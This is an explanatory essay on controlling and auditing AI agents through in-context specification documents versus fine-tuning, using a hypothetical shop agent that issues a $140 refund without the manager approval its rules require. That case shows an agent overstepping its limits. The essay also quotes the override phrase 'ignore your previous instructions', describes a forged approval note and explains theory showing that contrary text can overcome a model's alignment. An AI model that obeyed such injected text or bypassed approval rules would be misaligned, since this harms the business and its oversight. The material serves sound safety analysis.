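# Specification documents in context versus fine-tuning: controlling and auditing the behaviour of AI agents

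## What specification documents are and how they reach a model

A specification document is a natural-language text that states how an AI model or agent should behave. It may be a single line in a company's customer-service prompt or a statement of principles as long as a short book. Developers can either put the text in the model's context every time the model runs, or use it to train the model, after which the text no longer needs to be in the context. People who favour the first route argue that it keeps agents under control because, when an agent misbehaves, they can find the clause at fault and change it, whereas behaviour that comes from training is opaque. Judging that argument requires understanding how each route works.

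### Weights, context and fine-tuning

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and its *weights* and *context* determine what it produces. The weights are the numbers inside the model, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use it. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. The model handles this text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and can take in only a limited number at once.

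*Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how well models follow custom rules. Its notation, without the term for the model's intermediate reasoning, is p_θ(z | x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives response z to prompt x. Putting a rule in the context changes x but not θ, so it is called *in-context alignment*. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training, changes θ. Either can make a given response more or less likely, so they are alternative ways to control a model. People can read x as text, unlike θ, which is a list of numbers, often billions of them.

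Fine-tuning takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and a training program adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scorer has to recognise a good output, but nobody has to write one.

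With either method, developers can adjust every weight in the model or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Modeling for Training-free Building of Private Domain Multi Agent System*, name two kinds of add-on, adapter layers and low-rank updates, and note that such methods became vital for holding down costs once models reached tens of billions of parameters. In a low-rank update, training leaves a table of weights W (d rows, d columns) unchanged and learns two smaller tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), where r is much smaller than d. The model then computes with W + BA. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the add-on about 65,000. Anyone who holds the add-on can detach it to recover the original model.

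Cho and colleagues use *agent* in a practical sense, to mean a language model, or a module built on one, in a loop of observation and action. The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, assembles the context, runs the tools and keeps the records. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the loop. An early message lists the available tools, with some documentation for each. The model produces a message addressed to one of them. The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn.

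### How a harness assembles a context

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send questions to a manager and issue refunds. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. A customer asks for $140 back for a faulty coffee grinder, and the agent issues the refund without asking anyone.

If the shop relies on the context to convey its rule, the harness has to put the rule there. Coding agents, which write and edit software, show in detail how a harness does this. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, set out what the model receives in two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In Claude Code the order is:

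1. The system prompt, which the agent's maker writes.
2. A message with the role "user", which the harness inserts before the task. It opens with a preamble that includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Then come two instruction files: a user-level file, holding one person's preferences for all their projects, and the project's own file, CLAUDE.md.
3. The task that the person typed.
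4. Tool output, which piles up as the agent works. The project's existing code arrives only here, when the agent opens a file.

Codex CLI does much the same with files named AGENTS.md. It wraps them in a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS and leaves out the emphatic preamble.

A "user" message may contain a good deal of text that the user wrote earlier or never wrote at all, such as a project file that a colleague wrote two years ago. OpenAI's definition of the user role covers input from end users and also serves as a catch-all for data that the company wants to give the model. A role label therefore identifies the channel through which text reached the model, but is weak evidence about who wrote it.

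The shop's harness would be simpler. It would put the shop's instructions first, including the refund rule, followed by the descriptions of the refund tool and the order database, the customer's message, and finally whatever the database returns.

Developers and users may not see everything in the model's context. OpenAI warns that developers who build on its models may not know of system messages that OpenAI inserts, and may not receive the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the model's limit, the product cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Many agent harnesses instead use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier context with a summary. In either case, a rule can be in the shop's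 file but missing from the context at the time of the refund. To find out whether the agent had the rule, an investigator needs a record of what the model received at that step, not just the file.

### The instruction hierarchy

The texts in a context can conflict, and developers train models to rank them. This ranking is usually called the *instruction hierarchy*. In its simplest form, system instructions outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. Xu and Wu explain that the hierarchy is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will open.

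OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* it has six levels:

| Level | Where the text comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's own system messages | Root rules; OpenAI can also vary the Spec's system-level rules by system message |
| Developer | Customers who build on the models, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions |
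| User | End users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything higher; explicit user instructions also override the Spec's defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anything higher, including hints in the conversation |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Does not count as an instruction unless a higher level delegates authority to it |

OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so its scheme classes the text a business places ahead of the user's messages as a developer message, though most people call it a system prompt.

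OpenAI also describes how the model should apply the ranking. It should gather every instruction that might be relevant to the request, then discard any that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, that a later message at the same level supersedes, or that looks like a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the edition of 29 October 2026 with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. But the section on controlling side effects, which covers the unintended consequences of an agent's actions, moved from root to user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can override it.

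In the coffee grinder case, the refund rule has developer authority and the customer's demand for an immediate $140 has only user authority, so the rule wins and the agent should go to the manager. But the customer might also write, "Your manager already approved this on the phone." This is a factual claim, and the hierarchy ranks instructions. It gives much less guidance on which facts a model should believe. A genuine approval would probably reach the agent as tool output, in a reply from the manager's queue, and tool output has the least authority of any channel. The agent has to accept information from that channel while refusing commands from it, and a forged note in the order record would exploit the agent's acceptance of that information.

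The ranking is also a trained tendency, and nothing in the software enforces it. The model computes its response from the whole context at once, and whether it favours the shop's rule over the customer's insistence depends on its weights. Xu and Wu found that coding agents follow an outdated instruction file over the code in front of them, and they attribute this to the same tendency. How often models keep to the ranking has to be measured. A shop that wanted to enforce its refund limit in software could build a refund tool that rejects any amount above $100 without an approval code. The difficulties in this subject arise because so many rules (be courteous, don't give legal advice, use judgement with angry customers) are hard to turn into such a check.

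OpenAI's highest-ranking rules come from a text that it trains its models to follow, and that text need not appear in the context. Someone who reads a complete log of the shop's conversation may therefore not have read those rules.

### Three uses of a document

A specification document can be text that the model reads at run time, that developers use in training, or that only informs the public. People often conflate these uses when they argue about specification documents, but evidence about one use seldom applies to another.

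The shop's prompt, an AGENTS.md file and the description of a refund tool are all run-time texts, which affect the model only while they are in its context. If someone deletes or rewords the refund rule, the change takes effect in the next conversation.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is the clearest case of a document used for training. *Claude's Constitution* describes the text as the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, names Claude as its primary audience, and limits its scope to the mainline, general-access models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to make synthetic data and to rank responses. Synthetic data here means training text that a model generates, such as conversations in which an assistant acts as the constitution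 describes. Ranking means comparing candidate answers by how well they fit the constitution, so that training can favour the better ones.

A document used in training can leave traces that an outsider can recover, even when it is not in the prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. The document was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training. The constitution that Anthropic then published runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the system prompt it publishes for that model. Recitation is weak evidence about conduct, though, because a model could recite a document without following it.

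Some texts only inform the public. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, set out what the company expects of the people who use its products. Parts of the *Model Spec* also fall into this category, such as the promise that OpenAI will never intentionally use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. No model could carry out that promise, because it concerns OpenAI's own conduct.

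In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the overview is mainly for human readers and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model. Yet OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the document's primary audience and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, but the Spec does not describe how the training works. Others can also adapt the text for use in prompts. Zhang and colleagues drew on the Spec to write safety rules for their tests, then put those rules into the prompts of 33 models from several companies.

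For a model that learned from a document, reading the document reveals what the developer intended. It does not reveal what the model learned. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec:

- Training may lag behind the latest revision.
- Training can teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec by accident.
- No training process covers every situation.
- A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong somewhere new.

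The last of these is the most awkward for an investigator, because nothing looks amiss until the new situation arrives.

The lag is partly deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It also revises the text often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the reorganised edition ten weeks later. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that with that edition the company again acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anyone comparing a model's behaviour with the Spec therefore has to ask which edition the model's training could have used.

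A published document is still useful under these conditions. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that seems right. If the shop has written down its refund rule anywhere, everyone can agree that the $140 refund was a mistake. People can use the rule to judge the refund, but not to explain why it happened.

### Four questions in one claim

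The case for documents in context often begins with convenience. Cho and colleagues at Samsung propose SpecDoc, a method that puts structured documentation in the context in place of training. They point out that developers can update a prompt without a training run, while a model trained on last quarter's tool specifications may no longer match the current tools. This is a good argument that the instructions are easy to change, but the broader claim that documents make agents controllable and auditable involves at least four questions, and each needs its own measure.

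*Inspection* concerns whether people can examine what governs a behaviour. Anyone with access to a prompt can read it, which seems a clear advantage over fine-tuning, but reading it is of little use if the text is a poor guide to what the agent does. A fair test would be to give reviewers the prompt, or whatever materials the developer can supply for a trained model, and have them predict the agent's behaviour in cases they haven't seen. If reviewers with the document predict no better than reviewers without it, being able to read it has helped them very little.

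*Attribution* means identifying the clause, input or training data that caused a particular action. Researchers can measure a clause's effect by replaying the conversation many times with the clause and many times without it, then taking the difference in how often the action occurs: P(action | context) − P(action | context without the clause). Many replays are necessary because the same model can respond differently to the same context. If the agent issues the $140 refund in 90 of 100 replays without the rule and in 30 of 100 with it, the rule reduces the refund rate by 60 percentage points, but something else still leads the agent to break the rule in 30 of 100 replays. For training data, the equivalent comparison is between a model trained with the suspect examples and one trained without them, which takes far more computation. Researchers can also test a tracing method by planting a known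 cause and counting how often the method finds it.

*Correction* concerns whether people can remove a fault without creating others, and measuring it takes two numbers. Suppose the shop rewrites its rule in sterner language. The first number is the share of large refunds the agent now sends to a manager, including requests phrased in ways nobody tried before the edit. The second is how much the agent's other behaviour has changed. If the agent starts asking for approval of a $12 refund, it is applying the rule too broadly, and a shop that checks only the first number will wrongly call the edit a success. The comparison should also include time and cost, since an edit takes minutes and a training run may take days.

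*Reliability* concerns how consistently the behaviour meets the rules that apply, in long conversations and under pressure as well as in easy cases. The measure is *adherence*, the share of applicable cases in which the agent complies, and the word "applicable" matters. An agent that handles a thousand $20 refunds has not shown that it follows the $100 rule. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having a second model mark each rule as met, broken or not relevant to the response, and they leave out the irrelevant ones when they work out what share of the ordinary rules a response meets. They also treat safety rules differently from the rest. A response scores

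s = (1 − R)(α + (1 − α)r),

where R is 1 if the response breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, r is the share of the other relevant rules that it meets, and α is a floor that they set at 0.3. A response that breaks no safety rule and meets eight of ten other rules scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If it breaks one safety rule it scores zero, however polite and well formatted it is. A shop might well want to treat its refund limit that way. Even then the volume counts: at 99% adherence, an agent that handles 10,000 large refunds a year issues 100 of them without approval.

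*Auditability* usually means inspection and attribution together, and *controllability* mostly means correction. An agent's behaviour can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a rule in plain English is easy to inspect, but it is not very reliable if the agent breaks it one time in twenty. A trained habit might hold in every test even though nobody can explain it.

### Investigating the $140 refund

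Suppose first that the rule was in the context. If the harness kept proper records, an investigator can look at:

- The exact context at the step where the model called the refund tool. This establishes whether the rule was there, in which wording, and whether compaction had removed it or blurred it.
- Anything else in that context that pulled the other way. Perhaps the tool's description gives a limit of $500, or another line urges the agent to settle complaints in one reply, or the customer claimed that a manager had agreed.
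- The model's written reasoning, where the provider releases it. It may or may not reflect what produced the action.
- Replays of the conversation with the rule removed, reworded or moved, or with the customer's claim deleted.

This may turn up a faulty clause, such as the $500 limit, that someone can fix that afternoon. But the log might instead show that the rule was clear, no other text competed with it, and the model still issued the refund. The fault then lies in how the weights responded to a good clause. This case is hard for people who favour documents to answer, and how much it weakens their argument depends on how common it is.

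Now suppose that the shop had fine-tuned the rule into the model and left it out of the prompt. The log still exists and still contains the customer's message and the order record, and the investigator can still vary those and replay. But the log contains no refund rule to check. The search moves to other materials:

- The written policy that guided the training, if there was one, and its version.
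- The training examples that involve refunds. It may turn out that every large refund in them was above $500, so that nothing taught the model where the line falls.
- The scoring, if the shop used reinforcement learning. A grader that rewarded quick resolutions could have taught the agent to skip the manager.
- Results from tests before release.
- The model as it was before training. If the shop trained a low-rank add-on, the investigator can detach it and run the same conversation on the original model. This shows what the add-on does as a whole. It does not isolate the refund rule from everything else the add-on learned.
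- The weights themselves, with whatever tools researchers have for interpreting them.

There is more evidence to examine than the word "opaque" suggests, but most of it is slow to use. Testing whether one batch of examples caused the refund, for instance, means training the model again without that batch. The evidence available also depends on who did the training. A shop that did its own fine-tuning has the examples and the scores. If the behaviour came from the company that built the model, the shop has only the log, its own replays and whatever that company chooses to publish.

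## What theory says about prompts and weights as means of control

Let p_θ(y | s, x) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y, given a specification document s and the rest of the context x, such as the customer's message and the order record. Editing s and training a new θ both change this distribution, so if one gives better control, it must be because of what people can know, undo or guarantee about the change.

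### Editing the text and changing the weights

When a shop edits s, it can list exactly which words it changed. It can also reverse the edit, because restoring the old text brings back the old distribution if nothing else has changed. The edit affects only that shop's deployment, since every other business that uses the model keeps its own document. A change to θ affects every conversation that runs on those weights. A shop that trains a detachable add-on regains much of the ability to reverse a change and confine it to one deployment, but it still has no list of changed words.

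The shop cannot tell from any of this how much the agent's behaviour will change. For a given input, one measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities under the old and new documents, D_KL(p_θ(· | s, x) ‖ p_θ(· | s′, x)). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. A small edit can change behaviour more than a large one. Deleting "not" from a refund rule could reverse the rule, while rewriting the entire courtesy section might change nothing a customer would notice.

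*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why small edits to the context sometimes have large effects. It treats text in the context as evidence that shifts the log-odds of a behaviour. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so the same added text barely changes the probability of the behaviour when it is near 0% or 100%, but changes it a great deal in between. Their model, fitted to yes/no questions about five personas, predicted the held-out probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B with an average correlation of 0.98. However, this was a small language model that saw up to 128 examples of one trait at a time, and the effects of a policy with forty interacting clauses may be harder to predict.

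The number of weights changed, like the number of words changed in a prompt, is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Trainers can, however, penalise change in behaviour directly, by rewarding good outputs and subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward attainable at each level of divergence. But this divergence is an average, so it can be small even when behaviour changes greatly on rare requests, such as refunds above $100.

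Finding the right edit to a prompt can also be hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt of bounded length for a given model and task is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always succeed unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and training a network optimally is also hard in the worst case. Some faults are still easy to fix by hand, such as a missing dollar figure.

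### The argument from readability

The case for documents as a means of audit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can read the document.
2. The agent's behaviour follows the document.
3. So the document explains the behaviour.

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) identify much the same assumptions behind attempts to regulate AI through system prompts. They reviewed 287 research papers, a US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and found contradictory claims about what system prompts achieve. They point out that regulators can control the text of a prompt without controlling the AI's behaviour.

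People can usually read the document, but Neumann and colleagues report two exceptions. Providers keep some prompts confidential, and prompts written by an optimisation program can be hard for a person to interpret.

The premise that behaviour follows the document is much weaker, because trained weights interpret the text. Given the same s, a model with weights θ′ has the output distribution p_θ′(y | s, x), which may be quite different. If the shop's provider replaces the model, the refund rule may have a different effect even though its wording has not changed. A programming language has a published definition that fixes what each line of code does, but nothing similar fixes what a model will do with "use judgement with angry customers".

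Even perfect compliance with a specification document would not establish that the document causes the behaviour. An agent whose document requires courtesy might have been courteous anyway because of its training. Only comparing the agent's behaviour with and without that clause can show whether the clause has an effect.

Defenders of specification documents can reasonably reply that a changed text is easy to test. The shop can compare the agent's behaviour before and after the change without understanding the weights θ, although replay experiments have difficulties discussed later. The test doesn't need many cases either. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, 185 independent cases are enough to measure adherence to within ten percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence.

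That figure assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the wording. If the shop keeps adjusting the rule until the tests pass, it may end up with a text that suits those tests and little else. Yu and colleagues give a bound that holds for every prompt of up to L tokens at once, however someone found it:

N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)))² / ε²,

where N is the number of test cases, T the size of the vocabulary, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For a 1,000-token document and a vocabulary of 100,000, the same precision as before takes about 9.3 million cases. People who edit by hand explore a minute fraction of the possible texts, so they need nothing like that many. But the number does have to grow with the length of the prompt in the worst case, and a shop that tunes its wording should keep some test cases back.

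I think the reply succeeds, but only by changing the claim. An auditor can form hypotheses about the $140 refund by reading the document, but needs experiments to decide between them. The document makes it easy to run an experiment on each clause, which is useful but not the same as transparency.

### How contrary text can outweigh a document

The rest of the context may push against the document. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how much contrary text it takes to overcome a model's good behaviour. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and they assume the following:

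- The model's distribution over text is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. The bad component's starting weight, α, may be tiny but is not zero.
- Whatever the prompt, the bad component's expected score is no higher than γ, a negative number.
- The two components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence typical of P₋ raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ by more than β on average.

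By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad component after some text t are its starting odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(t)/P₊(t). Enough text that is likelier under P₋ will therefore overcome any starting odds. Wolf and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a text of about

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. Since α enters through a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

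A second theorem covers a model that already has a well-behaved document in its context. It needs extra assumptions, chiefly a ceiling β′ on how strongly a sentence favours one component on average. Under these assumptions, a long enough contrary text can still overcome the document. The length that the proof guarantees to be enough grows linearly with the document's length |s|, with a main added term of (β′/β)|s|. This guaranteed length is only an upper limit, and a shorter text might be enough, so the theorem does not prove that a longer document protects better.

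Suppose, as a toy example, that the odds of unwanted behaviour start at 1 to 99 and each contrary sentence doubles them. The behaviour first becomes more likely than not after seven sentences, when the odds reach 128 to 99. If a document cuts the starting odds sixteenfold, to 1 to 1,584, it takes four more sentences to offset this, for a total of 11.

| Contrary sentences | Chance of unwanted behaviour, no document | Chance with the document |
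|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 39% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 56% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 11 | 95% | 56% |

Fine-tuning that cut the starting odds sixteenfold would produce the same table. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer prompts over fine-tuning or the reverse, and it would stop applying only if a method brought α to zero. Fine-tuning might even do worse than a prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be about five times larger in a chat-tuned Llama 2 model than in the version without that tuning, and they conjecture that such tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. In the toy case, if training cuts the odds sixteenfold but each contrary sentence then quadruples them, the odds pass 1:1 at six sentences, sooner than with no training.

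The least realistic assumption is that the odds double at a constant rate. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates less than proportionally with the number of examples. If the number of doublings grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the odds would pass 1:1 after 44 sentences without the document and 113 with it, which makes the document look much more useful.

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, using a separately tuned model in place of the bad component because nobody can extract the real one. The shift came after roughly three sentences, and an aligning prompt delayed it by about one. These numbers are for a 2023 model, and it is an open question whether the components of current models stay distinguishable over long texts. The theorem shows that a text that can cause the shift exists, but not how often a shop's customers will write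 one. It also does not apply to a refund tool that rejects unapproved amounts in software.

### What a prompt can draw out of fixed weights

A document may ask for something the weights cannot supply. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, located one such limit in attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token counts at a given position. Let A_ij be the share of attention that position i gives to content token j. Put one extra token in front, and suppose it takes a share a_i. Every other share becomes A_ij(1 − a_i). The extra token draws attention from all the content in the same proportion, so if the model attended twice as much to the price as to the date, it still does. The layer's output changes from t_i to

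a_i v + (1 − a_i) t_i,

where v is a vector that depends only on the added token. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can rearrange the shares themselves.

The experiments used prefix-tuning, in which a training program chooses vectors to add at every layer. Any prompt made of words is a special case of such a prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't. A small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning and 0% after prefix-tuning. When a model had already learned four tasks, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a counting task, prefix-tuning reached only 1% accuracy, while a low-rank add-on with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92%.

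Similarly, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue from Bayesian theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a prompt can pick out one of a model's training tasks but cannot in general supply a substantially new one, because an ideal predictor treats the prompt as evidence about which training task it faces. They trained networks to predict flips of coins of every bias. A learned prefix could then adapt a network to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prefix could adapt it fully to an even mixture of 20% and 80% coins, although changing the weights could.

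It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. The fixed-proportion result is exact only within one layer, because the altered output changes what the next layer attends to, and Petrov and colleagues leave large pretrained models as an open question. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that fixed attention patterns are why prefix-tuning performs poorly, and reports that longer prefixes shift attention more. Genewein and colleagues also note that it is hard to say what would count as new to a frontier model. Comparing a refund with $100 certainly would not, so this limit is unlikely to be the problem in the shop's case. But if a document can only select among skills, it cannot remove a bad one.

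A prompt's influence also depends on its length relative to the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect on each token approaches zero. When the prompt is vastly longer than the answer, it outweighs the question, and the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Some transformers avoid both problems if the ratio of prompt length to answer length stays fixed. These results are compatible with proofs that prompts can make a transformer compute anything, because those proofs use purpose-built transformers or learned vectors in place of words. The theorems establish only that thresholds exist, so finding out whether a real agent's two-hour session crosses one requires measuring adherence.

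### Context as a temporary change of weights

So far text and weights have looked like separate levers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of one can be rewritten exactly as a change in the other. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer feeds a small network that begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights W. For a given token, let a be the attention output without the document and a + d the output with it. Define

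ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d), so the block gives the same result with altered weights and no document as it does with its original weights and the document. ΔW also has rank one, like the smallest possible low-rank add-on.

Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence on a ten-layer transformer trained for linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to designs like those of Gemma and Llama.

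This identity does not show that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning or just as opaque. Both a and d depend on the token, so ΔW differs from token to token, and in general no single fixed update reproduces a document exactly. The model never computes ΔW, and the identity would hold even for random weights, so it is no evidence that a current model has learned or understood the rule. It does weaken the case for treating a document as a separate control channel whose effects can be read from its text, because reading the refund rule does not reveal d, just as reading a training example does not reveal how it changed θ.

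### Training a document into the weights

Although no fixed update reproduces a document exactly, training can approximate one. The technique is *context distillation*, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Developers run the original model, with weights θ₀, on many inputs with the document present. They then train a second copy, which does not see the document, to give the same output probabilities. In the form that *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) uses, the quantity to minimise is

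E_x[ D_KL( p_θ₀(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ].

Distillation trains a model to make the predictions it would make with the document in its context, which is different from fine-tuning it on the document's text. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts that 64 comes next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns to produce such lists but does not start out predicting 64.

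Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used context distillation to train task instructions into a model's weights and later overwrite them with new ones. A distilled document can therefore still be corrected, though this takes another training run. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes its own answers without the document. Training then moves the probabilities it assigns to those answers towards those assigned by a model that has the document in context, which corrects the mistakes the trained model actually makes.

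Auditability depends on what the developer keeps. If distillation worked perfectly, the original model with s in its context and the distilled copy would behave identically on every input, but only the original's log would contain the refund rule. An auditor who had s and θ₀ as well as the copy could compare the two models. They could also delete a clause from the original's context to predict how a copy distilled from the shorter document would behave. An auditor with only the copy could do neither, because there would be no original to run and no clause to delete.

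In practice, distillation does not guarantee that the copy follows a rule. The loss is an average over the inputs the developer chose, so if few of them involve large refunds, the copy can match the original almost everywhere and still fail to apply the $100 threshold. If the original breaks the rule in 30 of 100 cases, the copy is trained to do the same, because the loss measures how closely it matches the original. *When Context Returns* (2026) examines how a distilled model behaves when someone supplies the original context again, as a shop would if it trained its policy into the weights and forgot to delete the old prompt.

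## Experiments that set a prompt against fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues at Samsung built a tool-using assistant for manufacturing staff twice, first by fine-tuning a model and later by putting a specification document in the context. The second system scored higher, but the two differ in too many ways for the scores to show which method is better. They also state plainly that a document lets people find the clause at fault.

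### Samsung's two assistants

The document, SpecDoc, has an entry for every tool. An ordinary manual would describe a tool called GetMachineStatus in a line or two: give it a machine's ID and it returns Running, Stopped or Maintenance. The SpecDoc entry has ten parts:

1. What the tool does and when the agent should call it.
2. Who provides the tool and where its data come from.
3. The inputs, with the names that users give them (a machine ID may be a "machine number" or an "ID tag").
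4. The outputs, with the everyday words for them, such as "up" and "down".
5. Phrases that supply an input, so that "line 7" becomes machine 7.
6. What to do with the result, such as suggesting the error logs when a machine has stopped.
7. How to display the result.
8. What to do if an input is missing or the result is empty.
9. Tools that people often use before or after this one.
10. Special conditions, such as a different tool for questions about all the machines at once.

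The team aims to write down what a fine-tuned model would have learned from example dialogues. Most of this goes into the prompt of the agent that calls the tools. A list of factory terms goes to an orchestrator, a separate agent that decides whether a request needs a tool or just a chat. Domain experts then try the system, and when they find a fault, the team edits the text and tests again. For example, if the orchestrator misdirected a question because its instructions lacked a phrase, the team adds it.

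Cho and colleagues conclude that they "can often pinpoint" the part of the text that led the agent to do something wrong, whereas a fine-tuned model's reasoning is opaque. They do not say how many faults they traced or how many edits failed. If a fault disappears after an edit, that also shows only that the edit worked, not what caused the fault. Adding a phrase might fix a misdirected question even if an ambiguous line elsewhere in the prompt caused the problem.

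Their comparison of the two systems looks like this:

| | Fine-tuned system | System with SpecDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, fine-tuned | Two or three, not fine-tuned |
| Tools | 8, in 2 subject areas | 14, in 6 subject areas |
| Material | About 1,300 dialogues | A document covering the 14 tools |
| Time to prepare it | 8 months | 3 months |
| People | 2 developers, 3 engineers | 2 developers, 3 engineers, 5 domain experts |
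| Test queries | 480 | 540 |
| Right tool (endpoint) chosen | 87.9% | 97.0% |
| Inputs (slots) filled correctly | 77.5% | 82.6% |

The 9.1-point gap in choosing tools is unlikely to be due to chance. If each query counts once, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 3.3 points. The 5.1-point gap in filling in the inputs only just exceeds its margin of about 4.9 points.

But the document was only one of the things that changed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they built the systems at different times, so they brought lessons from the first to the second. The second system also used several models, and the tools and test queries had changed. A better choice of models could account for the whole improvement. The comparison might also understate the document's effect, since choosing among 14 tools is presumably harder than choosing among eight. To measure what the document contributed,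 Samsung would have to run the same model on the same tools and queries, once with SpecDoc in the context and once fine-tuned without it.

The results would also have allowed a test of the claim about pinpointing faults. At 82.6% accuracy, the second system filled in the inputs wrongly on about 94 of its 540 queries. Someone could have named the part of SpecDoc responsible for each failure, changed only that part, and counted how often this fixed the query without breaking others. Cho and colleagues report no such test, and they describe their work as conceptual and anecdotal.

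### Early work on base models

Researchers had already asked whether a prompt could replace instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model (one that just continues text) into an assistant. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, put a handful of example exchanges into the context of an untuned Llama 2 and found that it performed comparably to some fine-tuned models. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, needed only three fixed examples and a system prompt. But Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Lin and colleagues' method on standard benchmarks and found that it still performed worse than instruction tuning.

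This has limited bearing on agents today. The prompts mostly showed an assistant's manner by example and contained few rules that an agent could break. Hardly any business would deploy an untuned base model. In practice, the choice is between writing a prompt for a model that its developer has already trained heavily and training that model further.

### Rewriting the prompt against reinforcement learning

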